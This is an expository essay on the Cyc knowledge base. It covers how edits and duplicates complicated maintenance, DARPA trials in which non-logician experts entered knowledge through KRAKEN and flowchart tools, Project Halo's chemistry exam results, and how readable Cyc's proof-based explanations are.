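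Working in separate copies of Cyc makes it harder to know what an edit will do. Suppose one ontologist adds the rule that people on a shift are at the bakery, asks where Ana is and gets the right answer. In a different copy, another ontologist adds the rule that ill people are at home, asks the same question and also gets the expected answer. When both changes reach a central copy, Cyc has two conflicting arguments about where Ana is, even though both ontologists tested their work.

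Duplicates cause the opposite problem. If two assertions support the same conclusion and an ontologist deletes one because it is wrong, Cyc may still draw the conclusion from the other. Lenat and colleagues wanted to build Cyc as quickly as possible and didn't worry about occasional redundancy. There is little public information about how Cycorp looked for duplicates or removed bad rules.

An ontologist who wants to change an old assertion can find out where it came from, because Cyc keeps the source of each fact and rule. CycL allows assertions about other assertions, for example that an expert entered most of the rules about meningitis in 1975. The ontologist then knows whom to ask, if that person is still available. But the record doesn't usually include why the author chose that level of generality, or which exceptions they considered and rejected.

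A manual might have preserved some of this by explaining the notation and conventions, but it couldn't record the reasons behind millions of separate assertions. When Lenat's publisher brought out a book about Cyc in 1989, its editor jokingly listed *The Ontological Engineer's Handbook* at the front as a future title, due in 1997. In 1997, many people began asking for copies, and Lenat had to explain that the book didn't exist. Cycorp did write an internal handbook of that name, and Liu relies on version 0.7, which describes the CycL of 2002. The handbook was available online until the company removed most of its public documentation between 2014 and 2016.

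Suppose an ontologist wants to correct the rule about shared parts so that a horse and its leg can share a hoof. The rule is short and the exception is easy to write, but it is much harder to find out which answers will change. Cycorp has saved test queries that the ontologist can run before and after the edit, including the 3,748 difficult ones that Sharma and colleagues used. If the answers stay the same, the edit hasn't affected those queries. But it may have changed the answer to the question the rule was originally written for, if nobody saved that question as a test.

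## Experts without logic training: the DARPA programs of 1997 to 2004

An army officer who wanted to add military knowledge to Cyc normally had to explain it to an ontologist, who had to understand it well enough to write it in CycL. This was slow, and the officer could not check the result. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, ran two programs that dealt with the problem. High Performance Knowledge Bases, from 1997 to 1999, tested whether teams could quickly build large knowledge bases that answered questions analysts cared about. Rapid Knowledge Formation, from 2000 to 2004, tested whether subject-matter experts could write the assertions themselves.

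### A crisis in the Persian Gulf

DARPA budgeted $34 million for the first program and brought in more than 15 contractors. *The DARPA High-Performance Knowledge Bases Project* (Cohen, Schrag and colleagues, 1998) describes the program's main test, in which software had to answer questions about an invented conflict between Saudi Arabia and Iran. One question asked what risks Iran would face if it closed the Strait of Hormuz. The answer key included economic sanctions and a limited military response, with reasons and sources.

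The organisers didn't want anyone to prepare answers in advance, so they published question templates with blanks for the country, the action and so on. The blanks allowed billions of different questions, so the teams had to rely on general knowledge.

Two teams competed. Teknowledge, a software company, worked with Cycorp and used all of Cyc, which then had just under a million assertions. Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a defence contractor, combined smaller knowledge bases and reasoning programs from several universities and research institutes. It used the upper layer of Cyc's ontology but not the rest.

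In June 1998 each system faced seven batches of about 110 questions. Judges gave every answer up to three points each for correctness, explanation, sources and the formal translation of the question. After the first test batch, the teams had four days to improve their systems. The systems then tried the same questions again, followed by a batch of new ones. The organisers changed the scenario and repeated the cycle. Both systems did better on the second attempt and kept most of the gain on the new questions, so the teams had probably added general knowledge and not just patched individual answers.

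Teknowledge's system answered more questions than SAIC's in every batch, but the gap in accuracy was smaller if we count only the questions each system answered. On the first batch, practice questions that the teams had had for months, Teknowledge got full marks for correctness on nearly 80% of its answers, against nearly 70% for SAIC. On the next three batches the two were about even, at 60 to 70%. After the scenario changed, Teknowledge led by about ten percentage points. Cyc's size seems to have helped more with the number of questions answered than with accuracy. But the test didn't compare Cyc with a system that had none of it, because SAIC also used Cyc's upper ontology. Teknowledge and Cycorp had also added about 80,000 assertions for this problem, so the older assertions don't account for all of the system's performance.

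A second test gave less support to the idea that a bigger knowledge base is better. The systems had to work out how an enemy would get past a destroyed bridge or a blocked tunnel, and how long this would take. Two of the four systems used Cyc. The other two, from the University of Southern California and George Mason University, had the best combinations of coverage and correctness, and the evaluators judged that they performed at an expert level. The University of Edinburgh's Cyc-based planner attempted few problems and got them mostly right, while Teknowledge's attempted more with mixed results.

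### What the teams could reuse

Teknowledge's planner shows how reuse was supposed to work. The team wrote one rule that you must have control over a device to use it. The rule covered clearing rubble with a recovery vehicle, breaching a minefield with a mine plough, and cutting into a riverbank with a bulldozer, because Cyc already had a collection of events that included all three activities.

SAIC's team had more trouble. Cycorp had released the upper ontology in a language that SAIC's programs couldn't read, so the team first needed a translator. Then, although the assertions were in a readable form, people had to study the ontology in a graphical editor to understand how its concepts fitted together. Finally, they had to rewrite parts of it, because their theorem prover worked efficiently with functions and Cycorp had used predicates.

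*Does Prior Knowledge Facilitate the Development of Knowledge-Based Systems?* (Cohen, Chaudhri and colleagues, 1999) examines the reuse of existing knowledge during the first year of the program. The study found that some kinds of knowledge helped more than others and several factors affected how much of it people used.

Cyc's growth gives a rough idea of how much vocabulary its builders could reuse. For the crisis questions, they added about 8,000 concepts and the 80,000 assertions, or one new concept for every ten assertions. For the second DARPA program, they added nearly 4,000 concepts and over 133,000 assertions, or one for every 33. Cyc may have needed fewer new concepts per assertion as it grew, though the two programs covered different subjects and used different tools.

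### A session with KRAKEN

Cycorp's software for the second program was KRAKEN, short for "Knowledge-Rich Acquisition of Knowledge from Experts Who Are Non-Logicians". Matthews (2004), in *KRAKEN*, Cycorp's final report to DARPA, describes its tools. A session with them went roughly like this:

1. The expert types a sentence in English. If KRAKEN can't parse it, it shows the expert where it got stuck.
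2. If a word is new, the expert creates a concept for it. KRAKEN asks whether this is a kind of thing or one particular thing. It also asks about grammar, for example whether "many segways" sounds better than "much segway".
3. If the sentence is ambiguous, KRAKEN asks which meaning the expert intended. Matthews's invented example is "Do Americans eat dogs?" KRAKEN asks whether this means the animal or hot dogs, and then whether it means all Americans or just some.
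4. KRAKEN translates the chosen meaning into CycL and displays it in English. The expert accepts it, rejects it or replaces individual terms.
5. If the CycL sentence breaks a rule about what kinds of things a predicate can relate, KRAKEN suggests another fact that would make the sentence acceptable.
6. KRAKEN suggests more precise versions. For "Rover is a dog", it might suggest specific breeds.
7. KRAKEN asks questions of its own, based on what Cyc's assertions record about similar things.

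In the first two years, trained ontologists then reviewed what the experts had entered before adding it to Cyc.

The experts did almost all of this in English, so they could understand an assertion only as well as its English translation allowed. Matthews gives two CycL sentences that show the difficulty:

```
(relationAllExists mother American FemaleAnimal)
(relationExistsAll myPresident American President-HeadOfState)
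```

"Every American has a mother" and "every American has a president" have the same form in English but stand for different logical patterns. The first allows each American to have a different mother, while the second means that all Americans have the same president. People can tell which is which from what they know about mothers and presidents. An expert entering something less familiar can approve the English sentence without finding out which of the two patterns it stands for.

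KRAKEN's developers knew about this problem. When KRAKEN offered two meanings of one sentence, it used longer and more awkward wording to distinguish them. For example, it wouldn't offer "You enjoy basketball" twice, once for playing and once for watching. This helped only when KRAKEN had found both meanings and the expert was choosing between them.

Some experts started to write awkward English themselves because they thought it would be easier for Cyc to parse. Matthews suspected that science fiction films had encouraged them.

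### The first ten good rules

The first trial, in molecular biology, used an undergraduate textbook, *Essential Cell Biology*. Information Extraction and Transport, an outside company that ran the first two trials, had graduate students enter material from selected passages over several weeks. Cycorp had expected a hard science to avoid vague language, but the textbook mostly described molecules as if they were agents. CycL's vocabulary for deliberate action doesn't apply to molecules, so the students couldn't enter the textbook's sentences as written.

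The tools for writing rules and questions were also built for users telling stories about particular individuals, such as Ana at the bakery, but biologists mostly make general statements about kinds of molecules and processes. Four experts produced three rules between them, which Matthews considered mediocre.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the program switched from biology to military planning. In the second trial, two military experts had a week to enter two battle plans and write rules for criticising such plans. They had already practised with the tools in several long sessions. They entered 489 facts at about 11 an hour, slightly above DARPA's target of ten, and Cyc derived another 850 from them.

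The two experts also wrote ten rules, or one per person per day. That is far slower than the three an hour that Witbrock and colleagues reported for experts in trials, though these two spent much of the week on the plans. Matthews was encouraged that they could write rules at all, since many junior knowledge engineers couldn't. He also pointed out that their rules worked together. Three of them, in plainer English, were:

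1. If two battalions of a brigade are under attack, the brigade is under attack.
2. If a unit has orders to attack another unit, it is responsible for that unit.
3. If no blue unit is responsible for one of the red units, the plan deals badly with the enemy's strength.

Suppose a blue commander plans to attack two of a red brigade's three battalions. The first rule implies that the brigade is under attack, and the second that a blue unit is responsible for it, so the third rule produces no criticism of how the plan deals with the brigade. But if the plan lists the third battalion as a separate red unit, the same rule produces a criticism that the plan ignores that battalion, because none of these rules makes a unit responsible for every part of a brigade. An officer may or may not want that criticism, and reading the rules one at a time won't show that they produce it.

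The third rule also depends on how Cyc searches. Its CycL version applies when Cyc hasn't found a responsible blue unit. If Cyc runs out of time before inferring that a unit is attacking the brigade, it can criticise a good plan.

Even the printed English for these rules contains a mistake. The first rule refers to "two brigades in one battalion", but brigades are made up of battalions. The CycL is correct on this point, but it checks twice that the first attack is a military task and never checks the second. This is probably harmless, because only a task should be able to have a target. Anyone who read only the English would have objected to an error that isn't in the CycL and missed the duplicated check.

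One of the two experts, retired army lieutenant colonel Kerry Hines, found that principles such as "achieve surprise" were too vague to turn into rules until somebody decided how to measure them. The experts then had to learn how to break a rule into pieces that KRAKEN would accept. They also had to deal with gaps and errors in Cyc's existing military knowledge. Cyc's assertions were readable, but the experts usually discovered a gap or error only when something they had entered didn't work.

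### Flowcharts instead of rules

Hines concluded that rules were too complicated when people wrote them in isolation. By the time an officer asks whether vehicles can get up a hill, they have already established that the hill is high ground, that it lies near a route the enemy might take, and much else. A rule written in isolation has to include all of this as conditions, and Hines thought there would be too many for anybody to list or check.

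Officers avoid this problem by working through their questions in order. Hines drew the process as a flowchart, and Cycorp built a tool that let experts enter such charts directly. Lenat had wanted ontologists to spell out the assumptions behind each microtheory, but they rarely did. In a flowchart, the earlier boxes supply many of these assumptions.

Suppose the first box contains the question of whether there is high ground within a certain distance of a likely enemy route. A "yes" arrow leads to a second box, with the question of whether vehicles can reach the high ground. The expert attaches a precise query to each box, usually by combining or editing ready-made queries. The expert also has to specify in the tool that the ground in the second query is the terrain found by the first, because otherwise the second query would cover high ground anywhere.

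Cycorp ran the third trial itself. Three military veterans entered a chart for judging how well a defender could observe the enemy from a piece of terrain near Fort Hood in Texas. They had a few hours of training and worked in six sessions over two weeks. They drew 54 boxes and 72 arrows in about 48 hours, or slightly more than one box an hour. The 48 hours don't include the considerable time they had already spent drafting the charts in PowerPoint and discussing them with ontologists.

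The veterans didn't write general rules in this trial. The tool let them join queries with "and", but not with "or", "not" or "if". The arrows could express some of what those missing words would have. According to Matthews, Cycorp had difficulty finding a way to offer "or", "not" and "if" that people without training in logic could understand.

The chart worked after ontologists repaired it. Cyc concluded that most hills in the area gave a defender little advantage for observation, but that Stampede Mountain gave more, because it was high ground that soldiers could reach on foot and it overlooked a road the enemy might use.

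### What the veterans thought they had asked

Matthews reports that the veterans' work was good enough to go directly into the knowledge base. The list of repairs in the same report suggests a lower standard than that sounds. Of the 46 boxes for which the veterans had written queries, nine contained the same logical error. One veteran wanted to ask whether a machine gun and a possible enemy route were in sight of each other, and entered this:

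`(lineOfSight-ObjectToObject AvenueOfApproach MachineGun)`

#$AvenueOfApproach is the collection of all such routes, and #$MachineGun is the collection of all machine guns. The query therefore asks whether one collection can see the other. An ontologist changed it to the following, with the variables renamed here:

```
(and
  (isa ?ROUTE AvenueOfApproach)
  (isa ?GUN MachineGun)
  (lineOfSight-ObjectToObject ?ROUTE ?GUN))
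```

This version is about some route and some gun. The mistake in the original query would have been hard to notice in English, because Cyc displayed it as a question about whether "avenues of approach and machine guns" were in each other's line of sight, which is close to what the veteran meant. Cyc's rules about argument types should have blocked the original query, but the tool for choosing terms allowed it.

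When the ontologists asked about some of these queries, the veterans confirmed what they had meant. The veterans knew their subject and had read the English correctly, but they didn't know that the English stood for a different CycL query from the one they wanted.

One veteran, who had used CycL the year before and knew about the danger, made no errors of this kind. KRAKEN was meant to spare experts from learning logic, so it is awkward that the person with some experience of it did best. This isn't strong evidence if the veteran was Hines, as seems likely, because Hines had drawn only five of the boxes.

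Another four queries were well formed but didn't work as expected. One was supposed to find high ground between 0.25 and 18 kilometres from an enemy route, but its author had reversed the second limit, so it looked for high ground at least 18 kilometres away. This time the English translation was accurate and included the condition that "18 kilometers are less than or equal to DISTANCE". Matthews prints the translation as an example of clumsy wording that the veterans could understand, but mentions the mistake only in an appendix.

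In a third case, Cyc's English translation of a predicate was too loose. The predicate gave an object's location but worked only for a narrow range of cases. The translation didn't mention this limit, so the veteran could not tell it was the wrong predicate. The ontologist replaced it with a more general one.

The ontologists could make mistakes too. One of the nine faulty queries asked whether soldiers could reach high ground on foot. The corrected version in Matthews's appendix asks whether vehicles can reach it, and is identical to the correction for the next query, which was about vehicles. This may only be a copying error in the report, but if the same version went into Cyc, it would have ruled out hills that only infantry could climb.

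The ontologists also had to write queries for four boxes that had only English labels. They merged the three veterans' charts, removed duplicates, wrote the rules that made Cyc follow the arrows, and typed in map data that the software couldn't reliably fetch. Matthews expected programs to take over much of this work, and some of that automation was missing only because the project had run out of time. But confusion between kinds and individual things had caused trouble throughout the program, and Cycorp still considered it a significant problem at the end.

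Flowcharts made it easier for the veterans to express their own reasoning, but not necessarily to check somebody else's. People divided the same analysis into different boxes, in different orders, and many of these arrangements gave the same result. Matthews warned that an expert might not be able to tell whether a colleague's chart was wrong or just different.

### Facts in forms

Cycorp had more success using forms to collect plain facts. Its Factivore tool displayed a page of questions with blanks to fill in. Cycorp and SAIC, by then partners, developed it for the Terrorism Knowledge Base, a collection of facts about terrorists and their attacks, and the KRAKEN team adopted it. The military experts preferred it to KRAKEN's earlier interview tool, which asked questions one at a time, in no particular order, and often unrelated to war.

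A form is quick to use because its designer has already made the difficult decisions for every user. Recording that an attack took place in a certain city requires a constant for the attack, a predicate for its location and the right order of arguments. With a form, the user only has to name the city. Ontologists wrote the first forms by hand, and KRAKEN could later generate some from the questions that Cyc's existing assertions suggested.

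Forms cause their own errors. People tend to fill in a blank with whatever completes the English sentence it seems to belong to, and that answer may not fit the logical sentence behind it. The Factivore also created a new term, without prompting the user, when an answer didn't match an existing one. This is convenient when a user enters a person who isn't in Cyc yet, but if two users spell one man's name differently, Cyc could end up with two terms for him, each with only some of the facts.

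Here is how the rates compare:

| Who | What they entered | Amount or rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four biologists, first trial | Rules | 3 in several weeks |
| Two military experts, second trial | Rules | 10 in five days |
| The same two experts | Facts about battle plans | about 11 an hour |
| Military experts before the third trial | Mostly background facts, using forms and other tools | 30 to 33 assertions an hour |
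| Three veterans, third trial | Flowcharts | 40 to 52 assertions an hour |
| Three ontologists, over a similar period | Assertions of various kinds | 13 to 37 an hour |
| Lightly trained people, Terrorism Knowledge Base | Facts about attacks, in forms | 96 an hour |

The last figure comes from Witbrock and colleagues, who also found that many of those facts were incorrect. Matthews thought the veterans' rates compared "extremely favorably" with those of the ontologists, but acknowledged that the ontologists' assertions may have been more complex. The flowchart tool also turned every box and arrow into many assertions. The veterans' 2,251 assertions average about 42 per box, so they completed only about one box an hour.

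William Jarrold, who built Cycorp's testing system, objected to this kind of measure in general. In *Using an Ontology to Evaluate a Large Rule Based Ontology* (2003), he compared people who count assertions to programmers who boast about how many thousands of lines they have written, when the shorter program is often better. He suggested counting the questions a system answers correctly, though he admitted this was also very crude. However quickly someone had entered the reversed distance query, it would not count by his measure until somebody fixed it.

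Schrag, Pool and colleagues had meanwhile compared subject-matter experts (SMEs) with professional knowledge engineers who were building knowledge bases to the same specification. According to the abstract that Matthews reprints, they concluded in 2002 that large knowledge bases may be best built by teams that include both, "rather than by SMEs forced to work alone".

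## How Cyc explains its answers, and who can follow the explanations

In the DARPA trials, the veterans judged Cyc's English one query at a time. A user who asks Cyc why it reached a conclusion gets a series of such sentences and has to work out how they depend on one another.

Cycorp (2021) defines an answer's *justification* as a list of supports that show why Cyc returned the answer. The assertions on the list have supports of their own. Each of these is either a record of who entered the assertion and when, or a derivation, and Cycorp notes that some assertions have both. A user can therefore keep asking "why?" until they reach assertions that a person entered. From such records, Lenat and colleagues reported that Cyc's constant for medical implants dated from 26 August 1999 and that ontologists had added assertions about it in eight of the next ten years.

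### From a proof to a paragraph

A raw proof is hard to read even when the argument is simple. Take the parent who sees their daughter's first step. Lenat and Marcus write the situation and the rule about loving one's children in logic, and give the other rules in English. Below, P is the parent, D the daughter and E the event, and the formulas for the remaining rules are simplified guesses:

```
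 1. (isa P Person)                              given
 2. (daughter P D)                              given
 3. (sees P E)                                  given
 4. (firstStep D E)                             given
 5. (not (smilingDuring P E))                   assumed
 6. (implies (daughter ?X ?Y) (parent ?X ?Y))   rule
 7. (implies (and (isa ?X Person)
                  (parent ?X ?Y))
             (loves ?X ?Y))                     rule
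 8. (implies (and (isa ?X Person)
                  (daughter ?X ?Y))
             (loves ?X ?Y))                     from 6, 7
 9. (loves P D)                                 from 1, 2, 8
10. (isa D Person)                              missing
11. (implies (and (isa ?Y Person)
                  (firstStep ?Y ?E))
             (accomplishment ?Y ?E))            rule
12. (accomplishment D E)                        from 4, 10, 11
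13. (implies (sees ?X ?E)
             (knowsWhoDidWhat ?X ?E))           rule
14. (knowsWhoDidWhat P E)                       from 3, 13
15. (implies (and (loves ?X ?Y)
                  (accomplishment ?Y ?E)
                  (knowsWhoDidWhat ?X ?E))
             (happyAbout ?X ?E))                rule
16. (happyAbout P E)                            from 9, 12, 14, 15
17. (implies (happyAbout ?X ?E)
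             (smilingDuring ?X ?E))             rule
18. (smilingDuring P E)                         from 16, 17
19. contradiction                               from 5, 18
```

Cyc has templates for turning each formula into English, and further rules that join the sentences into what Lenat and Marcus call a "somewhat stilted but readable" paragraph. A readable version of this proof might be:

> The parent is smiling because the event makes the parent happy, and people smile when something makes them happy. It makes the parent happy because the parent loves the daughter and sees her accomplish something significant, which is taking her first step. The parent loves the daughter because daughters are children and people love their children.

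The paragraph starts with the conclusion and works back. It leaves out lines 5 and 19, which are there only because this method of proof starts by assuming the opposite of the conclusion. It also leaves out line 10, which says that the daughter is a person. The rule about first steps applies only to people, but neither the situation nor the six rules include this fact. Cyc would presumably get it from another assertion, which a full trace would list, but readers of the paragraph don't need to be told it.

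Another gap is harder to spot. By the rule in line 13, people who see an event know who did what. The parent therefore knows that the daughter took a step, but not that it was her first. A father who has been away for two weeks could watch his daughter's first step and assume that she had been walking for days. In the English version by Lenat and Marcus, the rule about happiness requires him to find out about the accomplishment, and he hasn't. Line 15 requires only that he know who did what, which hides the problem. Their own formula may deal with this, but the English version would read just as well if it didn't.

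Leaving out trivial steps can also hide mistakes. If Cyc concluded that a glacier was voluntarily moving its body, the faulty step would be a link from a narrower category to a broader one. These links are usually the dullest steps in a proof, so they are natural ones to leave out.

### Where the English comes from

The templates are assertions too, and ontologists write them. Lenat and colleagues print the one for #$valveProsthesisTypeImplanted, which relates a heart operation, a type of artificial valve and an individual valve. Without the grammatical machinery, it amounts to this:

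`in the heart valve replacement [1], [3] is implanted and is a [2]`

Cyc fills the slots with English phrases and chooses "is" or "are" to match the subject. One template covers every assertion that uses the predicate, so nobody has to write separate English for each one. But a badly worded template misleads readers wherever the predicate appears, as happened to the veteran who chose the wrong predicate for a location.

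Cyc also needs names for things it hasn't identified yet, such as the patients a doctor is looking for. About 1,750 assertions suggest suitable nouns, for example "diagnosis" for the second argument of #$hasDiagnosis. Otherwise, Cyc tries to name the thing after one of its types, starting with the most specific. As a result, a name could change while a user was refining a question. Users objected, and Cycorp made the names more stable.

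By 2005, Cyc could also explain answers that it had only partly proved. Suppose the manager asks who could have opened the bakery early this morning. Cyc has a rule that anyone who was nearby and had a key could have opened it, and a record that Ana was nearby, but nothing about whether she had a key. If it can't prove an answer, it can conjecture that she had one and offer her name provisionally. The explanation includes the conjecture, which the manager can confirm or deny. This is a sensible division of labour, because the manager knows who has keys and doesn't need to understand logic to say so. The same software also linked steps to outside sources where it could, and analysed the finished proof to decide how best to present it.

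### Three chemistry professors mark the explanations

The pilot phase of Project Halo, a little earlier, was probably the fullest public test of whether outsiders could follow Cyc's explanations. Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, wanted to build a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer scientific questions and teach students. In 2002 it hired three teams to find out how much of this existing technology could do.

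Each team had four months to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. The material was at the level of the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American secondary-school students take for university credit. Vulcan then gave the teams 100 new questions. They had two weeks to translate these into their own formal languages, and a committee checked that the translations neither added nor lost information. Vulcan's staff ran the sealed systems themselves.

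The chemistry professors who graded the exam divided it into 168 parts and gave each part up to one point for the answer and up to one for the explanation. Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues (2004), in *A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry*, point out that students who take the real exam aren't required to give these explanations.

| Team | Who encoded the chemistry | How it produced explanations | Correct on multiple choice | Time for the exam |
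|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRI International, with Boeing and the University of Texas at Austin | Knowledge engineers and four chemists | English written by hand for selected rules | about 70% | 5 hours |
| Ontoprise | Knowledge engineers | A second round of inference over a log of the first, with handwritten templates | about 70% | 2 hours |
| Cycorp | Knowledge engineers | Automatic English for every step, then filtering | slightly over 50% | over 12 hours, with a crash |

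All three systems did better than Vulcan had expected. Most of the professors gave each one over 40% for correctness. That corresponds to an AP grade of 3 out of 5, close to the student average of 2.82. SRI came first, slightly ahead of Ontoprise, and Cycorp was a close third.

Cycorp lost marks on multiple choice partly because of how Cyc chose its answers. Cyc looked for an option it could prove right and, if it found none, tried to rule out the wrong ones. Sometimes this left more than one option, which earned no marks. On the 25 detailed questions, most of them calculations, Cycorp did slightly better than the other teams. On another 25, which needed more general understanding and some common sense, SRI was clearly ahead. This surprised the organisers, because Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times larger than those of the other teams. Cycorp could not demonstrate a measurable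 advantage from the extra knowledge.

All the teams scored lower for explanations than for answers, partly because a system can rarely justify a wrong or missing answer. The professors liked SRI's explanations best and found Cycorp's the hardest to understand. Some of Cycorp's were more than 16 pages long. One professor, commenting on one of the three systems, wrote that no question on the exam needed more than half a page.

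Cyc produced an explanation for every question it answered correctly, and the professors rarely found a mistake in one. A typical comment was "calculations are correct but once again buried". Cyc could already put any detail into English, while the other teams had to write the English for each step they wanted to include. Cycorp's team therefore spent much of its effort filtering steps out, but still left too many in. Arithmetic was the worst part, because Cyc wrote out every step.

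This result shouldn't count against Cyc permanently, for several reasons. The professors read the explanations on paper, so they couldn't expand or collapse parts of them. UT-Austin Knowledge Systems Group's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems* partly blames this for the verbosity that lost the teams marks. The professors also graded independently, some more strictly than others, and their marks varied more for explanations than for answers, though all three ranked the systems in the same order overall. Cycorp had no chemists to help it choose what to emphasise, and it later reported substantial progress on filtering. Still, the professors knew the chemistry thoroughly, and they often couldn't find the point of derivations that were complete, mostly correct and written in English.

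### The most readable explanations were the least tied to the proof

SRI's team had assumed from the start that users wouldn't understand proofs, a lesson Barker and colleagues drew from the expert systems of earlier decades. In one exam question, students had to pick the products formed when a compound called sodium azide breaks down, the reaction that inflates air bags. SRI's ten-line explanation identified the type of reaction from the way electrons moved, classified it more narrowly as the breakdown of a two-element compound, and concluded that the products were sodium and nitrogen gas.

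To produce explanations like this, an engineer chose which facts to explain and wrote an opening and a closing sentence for each explanation. This took about three of the 28 person-months. Barker and colleagues acknowledged that the engineer had to write many rules twice, once formally and once in English, and that the software didn't check whether the two versions agreed. An explanation could also cite facts the system hadn't used. If the engineer made a mistake, the system could give a clear and convincing account of reasoning it hadn't done.

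Cyc's English had the opposite problem, because it followed the recorded steps so closely that it was mostly faithful but often unreadable. In *Abstracting Web Agent Proofs into Human-Level Justifications*, Furtado, Pinheiro and colleagues (2007) proposed a compromise for proofs in general. People would build a library of patterns, each replacing machine-level steps with a rule that means more to a human reader. In the first-step proof, for example, a pattern could replace lines 6 to 9 with "parents love their daughters". Each replacement stays tied to particular steps, so people can check a pattern once and reuse it. But they have to write the patterns first, and a pattern that leaves out an important condition will leave it out every time it is used.

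### Doctors at the Cleveland Clinic

Lenat and colleagues avoided some of these problems in the system they built with the Cleveland Clinic, because the doctors helped formulate the question and most of the reasoning was about medicine. Researchers there often wanted to find patients who met complicated conditions, such as a bloodstream infection within a month of an aortic valve replacement. Previously, the researcher explained the question to a medically trained colleague, who explained it to a database specialist. Most questions took between one and ten weeks to answer satisfactorily. By 2010, they took between 5 and 50 minutes:

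1. The researcher types the question in English. Cyc doesn't try to parse all of it, because it couldn't do so reliably for long medical questions.
2. Cyc recognises the terms and offers short English fragments with blanks, such as "pericardial valve model ___ was implanted". The researcher selects the ones that match the question.
3. Cyc fits them together. For example, it works out that the patient and the person who received the valve are the same, but that the surgeon is somebody else.
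4. The researcher reads the combined question in English, corrects it if necessary and runs it. Answers appear as Cyc finds them, so the researcher can stop early if the first few look wrong.
5. Clicking on an answer displays the reasoning behind it.

English was a poor way to present conditions about time. In "patients with an infection less than 30 days after an operation in 2009", "in 2009" could apply to either the infection or the operation. Users found it hard to keep track of such conditions in words, so the system also drew them on a timeline.

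The reasoning behind an answer could be short. In one case, the database recorded only that a patient had received a "Model9000IDE". Cyc's explanation included the facts that every 9000IDE is a pericardial aortic valve and that implanting one counts as replacing the patient's aortic valve. A heart specialist can check this quickly, and would probably notice if the model number belonged to a different valve.

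Justifications are also useful because they can show how Cyc defines a term. A doctor might ask for patients with an enlarged left atrium, one of the heart's upper chambers, but the database records only its diameter, so Cyc counts it as enlarged above 4.2 centimetres in men and 3.8 in women. A doctor who uses a different limit needs to know this before counting patients. Lenat and colleagues describe the rule for women as applying to adults, but the CycL they print has no age condition, so it seems to cover girls too. This probably does little harm, since a girl whose atrium exceeds the adult limit has an enlarged one, but a doctor who had read only the English would not know that the rule applied to her.

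Six years after the Halo results appeared, the explanations still contained too much. Lenat and colleagues wanted to remove whatever the doctors already knew, which meant giving Cyc a model of each user's knowledge and purpose. Somebody planning a study needs a different explanation from somebody treating a patient. Lenat's team had considered condensing and formatting answers a "frill", and were surprised to find it was one of the biggest factors in whether doctors used the system themselves. They measured how quickly doctors got answers, but didn't report how often doctors opened a justification or caught a mistake by reading one.

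### When there is no proof to show

Cyc's justifications explain the answers it finds. When it finds none, it has no proof to show, and the only full explanation is that everything it tried failed.

Chalupsky and Russ (2002) built a tool called WhyNot for the same DARPA program as KRAKEN and connected it to a version of Cyc with over a million facts and 35,000 rules. When a query failed, WhyNot looked for arguments that would have worked if one or two more facts had been true.

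Suppose somebody asks whether Fred speaks German. The knowledge base contains the fact that Phil is Fred's parent, but not either person's birthplace or Fred's citizenship. It also has rules that people speak their parents' native language and the national language of their country of citizenship. WhyNot suggests that Fred would speak German if Phil had been born in Germany, or if Fred were a German citizen. It scores the first suggestion 0.71 and the second 0.56, on a scale where 1 is a complete proof, because the knowledge base already contains more of the facts that the first argument needs. It also rejects arguments that break a known rule, such as one in which Fred is his own parent.

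One real query was "Can anthrax lethally infect animals?" Cyc had the fact that anthrax can lethally infect mammals, and a rule that whatever can infect a kind of host can infect its subtypes. WhyNot suggested that Cyc could answer the question if animals were a kind of mammal. That is backwards, and a user who accepted the suggestion would have damaged the knowledge base. Chalupsky and Russ explain that no knowledge was missing, because the question was about too general a category. Most people would answer yes because they would take "animals" to mean some animals, but the rule could only support an answer about animals in general.

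The suggestion was still useful to anyone who knew that not all animals are mammals, because it led them to the right part of the knowledge base. Chalupsky and Russ designed WhyNot mainly to find missing facts, and gave it no specific support for missing or faulty rules. WhyNot also used its own inference engine, which read Cyc's assertions from outside. Its output therefore showed what could have completed an argument, not what Cyc had tried before failing to find an answer.

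### Losing arguments and closed modules

When Cyc finds arguments on both sides, a trace of the winning one is only part of the explanation. In the example of Fred from Vitoria, Lenat and Marcus mention a third argument besides the two about Spaniards and residents of the city. It is that comparatively few people speak Basque, so Fred probably doesn't. To understand why Cyc concludes that he does, a reader needs all three arguments and the reason for preferring the one about Vitoria. According to Lenat and Marcus, Cyc produces a trace for each argument it finds, for and against, but they don't explain how it presents the ranking. A trace also can't include an argument that Cyc ran out of time to find, such as the one that Ana is ill.

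The heuristic-level modules raise a different difficulty. One exam question in the Halo pilot involved balancing the equation for burning butane. If a module returns the following, the reader can't see how it got there:

`2 C4H10 + 13 O2 → 8 CO2 + 10 H2O`

This hardly matters, because the reader can count 8 carbon, 20 hydrogen and 26 oxygen atoms on each side. Anyone can also check the answer from a module that solves quadratic equations by putting it back into the equation. It is harder to check a module's conclusion that something is absent, for example that no chain of links leads from one category to another. Cyc could show more of what its modules do, but the professors had already complained about how much arithmetic it showed.

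A trace can also be free of errors when the method is wrong for the problem. Another Halo question asked for the pH of a very dilute solution of phenol, a weak acid, and then asked whether the result was acceptable. The usual shortcut is to multiply the acid's constant, 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, by its concentration, 10⁻⁵, and take the square root. This gives a hydrogen-ion concentration of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ and a pH of about 7.4, which is alkaline, but dissolving an acid in water can't make it alkaline. The shortcut leaves out the hydrogen ions that come from the water itself, which matter when the solution is this dilute. All three systems failed the question badly. A trace of the calculation would show only correct arithmetic, and a reader who didn't already know that acids have a pH below 7 wouldn't notice the mistake.

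### Can a person follow a hundred steps?

Lenat and Marcus claim that even long arguments from a system like Cyc can be "both trustworthy and interpretable", because the system can show its whole line of reasoning and the source of each piece of knowledge. But many of Cyc's arguments run to a hundred steps or more.

Reading a hundred steps at ten seconds each would take about 17 minutes, and reading a thousand would take nearly three hours. These times don't include going back to earlier lines, which the reader will have to do. Line 16 of the first-step proof, for example, depends on four other lines, the earliest of them seven lines back. In a proof of a hundred steps, the reader may have to remember or look up a step from eighty lines earlier.

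If Cyc sorts a hundred steps into ten groups and summarises each group in a sentence, a reader can read the ten summaries and open only the group that looks doubtful, reading about 20 sentences instead of 100. But the reader can miss a mistake if the summary of the group containing it looks fine. For example, the summary "the parent has learned that the daughter accomplished something" gives a reader no reason to check whether the father has been away for two weeks.

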